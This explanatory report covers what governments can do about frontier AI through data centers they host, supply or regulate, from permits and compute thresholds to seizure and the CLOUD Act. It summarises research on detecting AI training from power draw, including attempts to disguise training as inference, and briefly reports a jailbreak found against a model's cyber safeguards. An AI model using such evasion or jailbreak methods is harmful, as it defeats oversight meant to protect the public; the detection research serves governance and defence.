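# What Hosting Frontier Computing Lets a State Do About AI

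## Computers, companies and states behind a frontier AI model

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their day, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies build and run them on large clusters of specialized chips in data centers. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on such clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of US GDP. Some governments host clusters by offering land and electricity. Others buy shares in the companies, often through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund.

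Either position gives a government some influence over AI. It is harder to say how much, and over what, because the building, the chips in it, the company using them and the finished model can each fall under a different state's jurisdiction.

### Training, inference and weights

To train a model, a company passes vast amounts of text, images and other data through a neural network while an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A training run takes weeks or months, whereas inference continues for as long as people use the model, often with many copies running at once in different places.

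Training and running a frontier model both need a cluster, a large group of chips wired together to work as a single machine. The chips usually sit close together, because sending data between distant buildings slows the work. The model's weights, however, are a file that can be copied elsewhere, and whoever holds a usable copy can run the model on suitable chips without repeating the training. A country can therefore host an entire training run and end up with the chips but not the model.

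### Why states act on the computers

Computing power, or "compute", is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. The usual argument for regulating AI through its computers comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which credits T. Hwang with an early version in 2018. Chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, and one person's use of them leaves no less for anyone else. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that follow from this difference or add to it: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is very concentrated.

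A large cluster is detectable, meaning hard to hide, because it fills a large building and draws a great deal of power. The research group Epoch AI, for example, uses satellite images to help track the UAE–US AI Campus, a data center project in Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates. Its page on the campus's first cluster, *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, starts with land clearing on June 9, 2025 and shows two buildings partly constructed by that November. The cluster has also drawn attention from Iran, whose armed forces issued a video in April 2026 naming it as a potential target, with a map that purported to show its location, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). But a satellite picture does not show which model the chips are training. To learn that, a government needs reports from the companies or some way of monitoring the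 work itself. Sastry and colleagues discuss both, and caution that some of the ideas in their paper still need fundamental research.

Excludable means that a state can keep someone from getting chips, though in practice it can do so only in part. A report in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* collection estimates how much computing power smugglers brought into China through 2025, despite US export controls. The median estimate equals 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly a third of all the compute in China. The range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which reflects how hard the trade is to observe. Renting also weakens exclusion, since a developer barred from buying a chip may still be able to use one over the internet.

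Compute is quantifiable, meaning that a regulator can measure it, roughly by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. No comparable unit exists for the quality of an algorithm.

The supply chain is no less concentrated than it was in 2024. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's designs account for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). China's Huawei is making the main attempt to bypass this supply chain, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

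These properties do not all help the same government. A concentrated supply chain helps the state that licenses exports, but does little for the country where the chips end up. Detection and measurement help the host country more, because its inspectors can enter the building. The power to deny access to the chips lies with whoever can refuse to ship them before delivery, and afterwards largely with whoever can block entry to the building or close a user's account.

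Sastry and colleagues also concede that AI capability depends on more than compute. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips. Control over large clusters gives control over large models, but some dangerous specialized models need little compute.

### Three company roles and four state roles

A data center involves three kinds of company: a site owner that owns the land and buildings, an operator that runs the data center, and a tenant, often an AI lab, that rents computing time. Any of them may own the chips, but the lab seldom does. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database of who owns the world's AI chips, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. When it released the data, Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had depended almost entirely on a handful of very large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers.

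A state can be involved in four ways. The host state has the data center on its territory. A home state is where one of the companies is headquartered or legally registered, so a single site usually has several home states. The supplier state decides, through export licenses, who may receive advanced chips. It may not be where the chips are made. TSMC's factories are mostly in Taiwan, but the United States issues the licenses that matter most. An investor state owns part of an AI company or a data center.

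G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the campus in Abu Dhabi. It is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president. A G42 subsidiary, Khazna Data Centers, is developing the first cluster, Stargate UAE, according to Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE*. EnterpriseAM reports that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user and G42 as the likely owner of the chips, which makes OpenAI both an operator and a tenant.

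For the two buildings involved so far, the UAE is thus both the host state and the home state of the site owner. It is also an investor state, because it agreed to put money into American data centers in return for the chips. The United States is the supplier state and the home state of OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. Japan has a smaller part as the home of SoftBank, another partner.

A state with none of these roles can still change the outcome. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that by September the UAE was revising its plan for a single 5-gigawatt campus and would probably spread the later data centers across the country, perhaps with some underground. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. The first phase is still going ahead. In December 2026 Khazna announced that it had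 finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and that the site was entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

### What 200 megawatts can train

Laws on frontier AI often impose requirements when a training run exceeds a set amount of computation. The two common thresholds are 10²⁵ operations, in the European Union's AI Act, and 10²⁶, in American state laws such as California's SB 53. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.

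The companies have not published a chip count. The usual figure of 100,000 comes from TrendForce, an analyst firm. According to The Times of Israel, TrendForce reasoned that one of Nvidia's GB300 servers holds 72 chips and draws about 140 kilowatts, so 200 megawatts can power about 1,400 servers, or roughly 100,000 chips.

Epoch AI measures clusters in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2023. It rates the full 1-gigawatt cluster at 2.02 million H100-equivalents, or 4.0 × 10²¹ operations per second, and the 200-megawatt first stage at 253,000. By the same ratio, the first stage runs at about 5.0 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or 5 × 10¹⁵ for each of 100,000 chips.

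That speed applies to arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, the chips run at half the rate. No training run reaches the rated speed either, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Forty percent utilization is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so for 8-bit arithmetic:

100,000 chips × 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations

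| Arithmetic | Total in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 14 hours | 6 days |
| 16-bit | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 28 hours | 12 days |

The total is roughly 80 to 160 times the lower threshold and 8 to 16 times the higher one, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Even at 16 bits and only 20 percent utilization, the run would still total almost four times the higher threshold of 10²⁶. The full one-gigawatt site, which Epoch AI expects around the start of 2028, could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁸ 8-bit operations in the same 90 days. That is eight times the computation for five times the power, presumably because the later chips will be more efficient. Megawatts are therefore a poor way to compare the computing capacity of sites of different ages.

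This calculation estimates the cluster's capacity and does not predict how it will be used. It assumes that the whole cluster works on one model for three months, but the two governments have described another purpose. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the official announcement of the May 2025 unveiling, presented the campus as a regional platform from which American cloud companies could offer fast responses to nearly half of the world's population. Such a platform would run inference, but the tenant could use the same chips for training, and a host that planned for a service center could end up with a training site.

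### Where the computing is, and who owns it

The United States hosts far more AI compute than any other country. In October 2026, Epoch AI published estimates, based on customs records, that 72 percent of the AI compute companies and governments have acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. The American share is growing, and was 78 percent of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, according to the same report, but those chips are slower on average.

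Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins's *Compute North vs. Compute South* counted the "cloud regions", or groups of data centers, in which six big cloud companies rented out AI chips in October 2023. China had 27 and the United States 22, but eight of the American regions offered the H100, then the best chip available, and no Chinese region did. The paper sorted countries into a "Compute North" with chips fit for training, a "Compute South" with older chips better suited to inference, and a "Compute Desert" with no public cloud AI compute. Its census left out private clusters and Google's own chips, and did not record how many chips each region had. A country's position can change quickly. In 2023, none of the UAE's three cloud regions had AI chips. The chips in the first 200 megawatts of its new campus will equal about 1.5 percent of the world total, which Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

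Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. The share of all American companies must be higher, because the five do not include SpaceX, whose Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the largest AI data center in the world. China's share can only be estimated roughly. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of the country's compute, China has about 2 million, or 12 percent of Stanford's world total, and Chinese companies presumably own most of it. These shares are also approximate because Epoch AI assigns chips to owners without strict legal or financial criteria.

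Neither map shows who uses the machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many of the largest systems are available over the internet, so their location does not determine who uses them. A lab in San Francisco can train on chips in Abu Dhabi that belong to an Emirati company, and the run will count as Emirati on both maps.

### Jurisdiction, control and leverage

People often say that a country "controls" the compute on its soil, which can mean that it has jurisdiction, control or leverage. Jurisdiction is the legal authority to make rules, judge disputes and enforce orders. Control is the ability to exercise that authority in practice. Leverage is the ability to change what another party does through a threat or promise that the state can carry out.

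States often have jurisdiction over computers they do not control. A state can write a law that covers computers abroad, but enforcing it there is difficult, and other states may contest it. Lehdonvirta and colleagues say this is why states with compute on their own territory are better placed to impose rules on it, though this does not put those states in control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares the parts of the AI supply chain that a country's companies hold with the parts on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine such positions, but only one is in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither kind of connection is enough to establish government control.

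A state can have leverage where it has no jurisdiction. The United States has no legal authority over the UAE's choice of technology partners, but it decides whether Nvidia's best chips can go there. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China to get them.

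## What a government can order at a data center on its territory

Borders limit a state's power to enforce its orders more strictly than its power to make rules or judge disputes. Its laws and courts can often reach what its companies do overseas, but its officials may not inspect or seize anything on another state's territory without that state's consent. The classic authority for this limit is the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice.

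The host is therefore the only government that can send officials into a data center without first asking another state. Some hosts offer to give up part of this authority. According to A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*, Luxembourg and Saudi Arabia have set themselves up to host data embassies, which are on their soil but fall under another country's law. Elsewhere the host keeps its full authority, and what it can do changes as the site goes from a plan to a working cluster.

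### Permits and grid connections

A large data center needs permission to build on the land and usually environmental permits, so a government can block one before construction by refusing any of these. Officials can do so without knowing anything about AI.

In July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul issued Executive Order No. 62, which directs the state's environmental agency to stop reviewing incomplete permit applications for building or expanding data centers that can draw 50 megawatts or more, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. The pause can apply to wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026). It exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, and local governments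 can still issue their own permits. The pause lasts until another agency finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, as Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes.

The state legislature had wanted a lower limit, and in June it passed a one-year moratorium on permits for sites of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026) reported that a bill with stringent rules had still not reached the governor in early December.

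Both limits are set in megawatts, which makes sense for protecting a power grid but works poorly for regulating AI. Fifty megawatts would power about 25,000 chips of the kind assumed for the first stage of Stargate UAE. With 8-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization, those chips would perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law, in about 23 days. A 20-megawatt site would need about 58 days. A developer could therefore stay just under either limit and still train a model that meets the threshold. The pause also leaves existing data centers running, and a developer that New York turns away can apply in another state.

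Rules based on size also tempt developers to divide their projects. The Dutch government decided some years ago to allow new hyperscale data centers in only two areas, Wieringermeer and Eemshaven. In the 2025–26 session, a member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, complained that Microsoft would still get a huge data center in Amsterdam because the developers had split it on paper into three towers.

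The power to refuse a permit often belongs to a province or town, not to the government that negotiates with foreign labs. In the United States, local opposition blocked or delayed an estimated $156 billion of data center projects in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. Some states have responded by overriding local governments. A West Virginia law, for example, bars counties and municipalities from limiting data centers "in any way".

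The federal government wants faster construction too, but its pressure on the states is indirect. A December 2025 executive order exempted data center laws from a draft federal law that would override state AI laws. It also directed agencies to find funding they could withhold from states with "onerous" AI laws, but did not exempt data center laws from that measure.

A data center can't run without electricity, so a host that has allowed one to be built can still refuse it a grid connection. In some American states an energy commission decides where large consumers may connect, and so in practice where data centers can go. Even without a refusal, the wait for a connection can delay a project. In May 2026 data centers waiting to connect to New York's grid had requested nearly 12 gigawatts, including more than 8 gigawatts requested in 2025, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S.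 state to impose a statewide data center*. A host can also attach conditions to a connection. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to cut their consumption during grid emergencies.

### Rules for a working data center

Once a site is running, the host can impose duties on its operator through a license or a general law. Existing duties mostly concern energy and security. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, for example, requires data centers with a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water efficiency, but A&O Shearman describes compliance as low.

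Many governments also class data centers as critical infrastructure, alongside power stations and water systems. Under the EU's NIS 2 directive on cybersecurity, operators must register with a national agency and manage their security risks. Breaking these rules can bring fines and personal liability for senior managers. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed to bar operators from using components in key equipment if they come from suppliers it designates as high-risk, with fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The UK, Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore have their own classifications. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that operators cannot pass these duties on to their tenants.

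Such rules make it harder to steal a model's weights and help keep the model available to its users. They do not regulate how a tenant trains the model. A host could add a license condition on training, such as a duty to notify the government before any run above 10²⁶ operations. But an agency can usually impose only the conditions its governing law allows. An environmental regulator, for example, could hardly require safety tests under a water law. A host that wants AI conditions in its licenses will therefore normally have to legislate first.

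Inspection works best for physical facts, such as the number of chips, their serial numbers and how cables connect the machines. But operators control access closely, even for routine visits. For example, visitors had to give a declaration before entering a Microsoft data center for a safety exercise. The Dutch interior ministry answered a regional safety official's query about the declaration in March 2025, according to the ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025).

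### What power draw reveals

A host can tell from the electricity meter how large a cluster is and how heavily it is being used, without entering the server room. The pattern of power use over time also gives a hint about the kind of work. During training, thousands of chips run near full power for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), so power use looks steady from hour to hour. Within seconds, however, it can fall to the idle level of 20 to 25 percent and recover. Power use during inference varies more randomly because it follows user requests.

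Measuring a chip's power draw more closely shows much more clearly what kind of work it is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times per second. They collected 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their detector distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models not used to develop it. It identified training mainly by the optimizer update, the step in which the program adjusts the model's weights.

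They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, which produced another 680 recordings. They hardened the detector against such disguises, but always left out the one they were testing. The detector caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the four disguises.

A host would need access to the servers to attach such probes, and a frontier cluster has tens of thousands of chips or more. A meter farther from the chips is easier to install, but it records the combined power use of many jobs and the cooling. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) addresses this harder problem, including cases where the operator tries to hide the training. It tests its methods on simulated data because it lacks measurements from real data centers.

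For now, a host state can be confident about the size of a cluster and can make a fair guess at whether it is training or serving models. Even a perfect detector of training would not show which model is being trained, what data it is trained on or what it will be able to do.

### The proposal to regulate through compute providers

The operator can see more than the electricity meter shows. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed basing regulation on this visibility by giving legal duties to "compute providers", companies that supply computing power to AI developers. These would include technology companies that supply their own AI teams.

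Under the proposal, providers would protect model weights and data from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, verify what customers report, and enforce the rules by refusing or withdrawing computing time. Banks already do something similar when they check customers' identities and flag suspicious payments.

Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before a very large training run. The provider would ask for proof of notification before giving a customer access to the chips. If the customer said it was training several small models, the provider would compare that claim with its own usage records. If the records looked like one large run, the provider would send them to the regulator for investigation.

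Heim and colleagues judged much of this feasible with information that providers already collect for billing and maintenance. A provider can estimate how many operations a large job used, and can probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference. It cannot check which data the customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code or data. To enforce a rule, providers can easily close an account, and often do, but they cannot single out one forbidden model without inspecting the customer's work. Their security is likely to stop opportunistic thieves but not persistent, well-resourced experts.

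Developers could get around the scheme by splitting a job between providers or moving it to a country with weaker rules, and a single host state cannot prevent this. Heim and colleagues therefore called for common standards and international adoption, but left the legal side of that to later research. A host acting alone would also have difficulty if the operator keeps its customer records at a headquarters abroad.

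Governments have since put little of the proposal into law. Heim and colleagues used President Biden's Executive Order 14110 as their case study because it called for American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department finished the rule imposing those duties. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to identify their customers and be able to shut down the computing resources those customers used, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The EU's AI Act and California's later law, SB 53, place their frontier-model duties on developers. Detection research is ahead of the law, and providers still mainly enforce their own terms of service.

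### Israeli military data on Dutch servers

A 2025 dispute over stored recordings shows how much a host learns without such a scheme. On August 6, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. DutchNews.nl (2025) reported that files suggested Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July, or about 200 million hours of audio, with a smaller amount in Ireland.

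The Dutch government appears to have learned of this from the press. Arab News' *Dutch activists scale Microsoft data center roof over Israeli military use* reported that Foreign Minister Caspar Veldkamp told parliament he did not know what the servers held. Christine Teunissen, a member of parliament, then asked the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, to investigate. His September 23 answer, in Teunissen and Karremans's *Vragen van het lid Teunissen (PvdD) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), is unusually frank about the limits of a host state's power.

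Karremans could not say whether the data was there. Data center operators have no duty to tell the Dutch authorities what kind of data they store, and Microsoft had told the ministry that it could not confirm the report. The government would need a legal basis to investigate data that third parties store, and Karremans did not have one. He also could not have ordered Microsoft to monitor its customers, because the EU's Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. Companies must still act once they know of illegal content. Under the act, the country where a company has its main EU establishment supervises it, even if the servers are in another country. Dutch criminal law can apply to crimes committed through servers in the Netherlands, but prosecutors decide whether to investigate.

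Two days later, Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, as its president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025). The reviewers had worked from Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages, without opening the customer's files. They found evidence that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments.

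By then the recordings had probably left the Netherlands. Unit 8200 appears to have moved them within days of the first article, according to the Guardian report quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Israeli officials said the unit had backed up the data before it lost access, according to Lawfare. Microsoft later said the customer had chosen to transfer its data in August, AFP's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025) reports. That December the campaign group Eko filed a data protection complaint in Ireland, whose regulator takes the lead on Microsoft because the company's European headquarters are there.

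The case closely fits the feasibility estimates of Heim and colleagues. The provider's business records showed who the customer was and that it used storage and AI services, but they did not show the content. The provider could also act against the account. The Netherlands could physically reach the servers throughout, but the minister lacked information and a legal basis for getting it.

AI weights would be easier to move than the recordings were. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A connection that could carry 11,500 terabytes in a week would carry it in under two minutes.

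### Orders to hand over data

Unlike the Dutch minister, prosecutors and courts can order an operator to hand over the data it stores. But tenants commonly encrypt their files, and if a tenant keeps the keys on its own servers abroad, the operator has nothing usable to hand over. The host state can order the tenant to supply the keys, but the tenant's home state may forbid the tenant to comply.

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit. But chips need readable weights to train or run a model, and whoever controls the machines while they do so may be able to copy the weights from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory that the operator's software cannot read, and issues a signed statement of the hardware and software in use. The tenant's key server checks the statement and sends the decryption key directly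 to the protected area. If officials unplug the machine, the key and the readable weights disappear from memory, leaving only encrypted files on the disks.

This protection is weaker against someone with physical access to a running machine, which a host state can get. In 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which a cheap device attached to the memory extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors. A host state that wanted a lab's weights would have to prepare a similar attack before the tenant noticed and withdrew its keys.

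Confidential computing could also help a regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers might one day use it to prove facts about their training, such as the type of data they used, without revealing the data. That would require more research and the customers' participation.

### Shutdown, seizure and expropriation

A government doesn't need encryption keys to have machines shut down. Some critical-infrastructure laws let governments give operators orders in an emergency. In Australia, the responsible minister can authorize officials to direct an operator to take or stop a specific action during a serious incident that the operator is unwilling or unable to deal with. Police can also shut down machines as part of a criminal case. In May 2024, an international operation against networks of hijacked computers took 33 servers offline in several Dutch data centers, according to a government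 letter to the Tweede Kamer. The investigators had identified the servers and had legal authority to act against them.

A shutdown may destroy less than it seems to, because labs save copies of a model, known as checkpoints, at intervals during training. A tenant with a recent checkpoint in another country loses only the training done since it was saved, but still has to find another cluster of the same size, which could take months. For a model already in service, the tenant can send users' requests to other sites if they have spare capacity.

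A state that seizes a data center takes possession of the machines, sometimes only for the length of an investigation, while expropriation makes the state the permanent owner, as has happened with oil fields and mines. International law allows expropriation on conditions set out in investment treaties, typically a public purpose, equal treatment, due process and prompt payment of the property's market value. If the state pays too little, the foreign investor can usually go to international arbitration, where arbitrators normally award money rather than order the site's return. Many treaties also cover measures that destroy an investment's value without taking it from its owner, so a permanent shutdown order could lead to a claim.

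An investment treaty between two states protects investors from one state who invest in the other. It could therefore allow a foreign company that owns the chips to bring a claim against the host government, but not a local company that owns the building. An AI lab that only rents computing time may have to argue that its contract counts as an investment.

### Stopping and steering

The host's powers have different effects on a model in training, on stored weights and on a model in service:

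| Host power | Training run | Stored weights | Model in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a permit or grid connection | Prevents runs at the planned site | No effect on existing copies | Limits future capacity |
| License conditions and security duties | Can require notice of large runs, if the law provides for it | Make theft harder | Make outages less likely |
| Inspection and disclosure orders | Reveal the scale, and perhaps that training is under way | Yield encrypted files unless someone supplies the keys | Reveal the customer and the amount of use |
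| Emergency shutdown | Interrupts the run until the tenant finds other chips | Copies elsewhere survive | Ends service from this site |
| Seizure or expropriation | Ends the run and gives the host the chips | Gives the host the disks, but seldom readable weights | Gives the host the machines, but not necessarily a working model |

Most of these powers let a host government stop something, but steering a lab's work is harder. If a host wanted a lab to train its model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, the lab's engineers would have to change the training data or the way they reward the model's answers, then test the result. The data center's operator controls neither the data nor the training code, and the engineers may all work in another country. The host can threaten to cut the power unless the lab complies, but carrying out the threat could deter later investors. Even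 if the lab agrees, the host cannot check the change without access to the model or evidence from the lab.

A host has the same difficulty with a model in service. It can have the operator close the tenant's account, but to change the model's answers it needs the tenant to retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or filter its output. A host that obtains readable weights can retrain the model without the tenant, but this changes only the host's copy, and the tenant can go on using the original elsewhere.

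## When another state has authority over the company that runs the data center

A lab can often refuse a host state that wants changes to its model, but refusing its home state is much harder. Under the nationality principle, international law lets a state regulate its nationals, including companies, wherever they act. A home state can therefore order a company to act at a data center on another continent without sending anyone there, because the managers who receive the order and the assets a court could seize are within its borders.

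A company's home state can be unclear. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice looked to the place of incorporation and the registered office. But large companies often run their foreign sites through local subsidiaries, which are nationals of the host state.

The United States has sometimes claimed authority over foreign subsidiaries because American companies control them. In June 1982 the Reagan administration forbade such subsidiaries to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. France ordered Dresser France, whose parent company was Texan, to deliver its compressors anyway, and a court in The Hague ordered another American company's Dutch subsidiary to honor its contract. The administration punished Dresser France by cutting off its American supplies, but lifted the pipeline ban that November.

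Dresser France could obey the French government because its compressors were already built and ready to ship. A subsidiary that runs a data center depends on its parent every day for software updates, login systems and often engineers. A host state that ordered the subsidiary to keep working against its parent's wishes would probably have less success than France did.

### The Microsoft Ireland warrant and the CLOUD Act

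In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails in a Microsoft account, as part of a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States. The emails were on a server in Dublin, and Microsoft asked the court to cancel the part of the warrant that covered them.

No one disputed that Microsoft's American staff could retrieve the emails from their desks. The dispute was over whether a warrant under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that does not mention servers abroad, covered emails stored in Dublin. The government argued that it did, because the warrant concerned only what Microsoft disclosed in the United States. Microsoft argued that the search would take place in Dublin, so prosecutors should ask Ireland for help under the two countries' legal assistance treaty. The trial court sided with the government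 in 2014. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2016, reasoning that Congress had not extended the law abroad and that the invasion of privacy would happen where Microsoft stored the emails.

The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. In March, before the Court ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Prosecutors got a new warrant under the act, and the Court dismissed the case as moot in April.

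The test is now whether the provider controls the data. Prosecutors still need a warrant for the contents of an account, and the provider must be subject to American jurisdiction. A foreign company can meet that condition if it does enough business in the United States.

The act has a procedure for conflicts with the host's law, but few host states benefit from it. A provider has 14 days to challenge an order if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither an American nor a US resident, and that disclosure risks breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". To qualify, a government needs an agreement with the United States and must give providers a similar right to object. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. The agreements also let these governments send orders straight to American providers, though not to target Americans.

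Even then, the judge can cancel or change the order only after finding that disclosure would break the foreign law and that the interests of justice favor the provider. The judge weighs both governments' interests, the penalties the provider faces, the customer's ties to the United States, the importance of the data, and whether investigators could get it in time some other way.

This procedure does not help a host that has no agreement. The provider can still ask the judge to show restraint under comity, an older doctrine of respect for other states' laws, but the judge may order disclosure anyway. The provider may then have to break one country's law to obey the other's. Under the EU's data protection regulation, for example, a foreign court order alone does not justify sending personal data abroad unless it is based on an international agreement.

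For AI, the act mainly affects access to stored files. If an American cloud company kept a lab's model weights in Abu Dhabi, a US warrant could require the company to hand them over. The act created no new duty to decrypt data the customer had encrypted, and it does not let the US government stop a training run or take a model out of service.

### How much foreign computing has American operators

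How far the United States could extend such authority depends on who runs the world's data centers. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to determine this for sites outside the United States. They searched for projects in 193 countries with Perplexity, an AI search tool, and checked each entry in their dataset by hand. When they stopped in the third quarter of 2024, the dataset contained 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

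| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

Counting data centers gives a server room the same weight as a giant campus. Weighting by investment corrects for this and raises the American share from 18 to 48 percent, because American companies tend to run the expensive sites. But investment is a rough measure of computing power. Land and labor cost more in some countries, large buyers get discounts on chips, and companies may never spend an announced budget. Investment figures were also unavailable for many projects. The 48 percent figure is therefore decent evidence that American companies run many of the largest sites, but it doesn't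 reliably show how many AI chips they run abroad.

The unidentified operators are a bigger problem. The American share of investment with a known operator is about 75 percent, and Richardson and colleagues suggest that their estimate may understate the American role. The estimate could also overstate that role, because news reports are more likely to name Microsoft than an obscure local firm, so the unidentified projects may well have a smaller American share than the rest. The sample also leans toward projects that governments promote, because the search question was about "sovereign compute projects".

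The researchers estimated America's total reach at 76 percent of world capacity by adding the 54 percent that the analyst firm Synergy places in the United States to 48 percent of the remainder. But Synergy's figure covers all large data centers, not just those used for AI. Epoch AI's estimates from October 2026 put 72 percent of AI compute in the United States and 18 percent outside both America and China. If American companies run 56 percent of that 18 percent, the same as the share of AI investment they run in the study, the total is about 82 percent. If they also run all the AI projects with no identified operator, it is about 87 percent.

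By these rough numbers, American operators add 10 to 15 percentage points to the share the United States can already reach on its own soil. The data predate the Gulf deals of 2025, so a newer count of operators would be useful. Epoch AI has more recent figures on who owns AI chips, but they don't separate sites in America from those abroad.

Even where a state may have authority, compliance is also far from assured. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate its claims of authority with host governments. In June 2026, however, it found a way to affect AI use in every host country without negotiating.

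### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards to block dangerous requests, especially requests for help with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing, found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The government learned of their report.

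On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license for any export, re-export or transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person includes anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, so the order covered such employees even in Anthropic's American offices.

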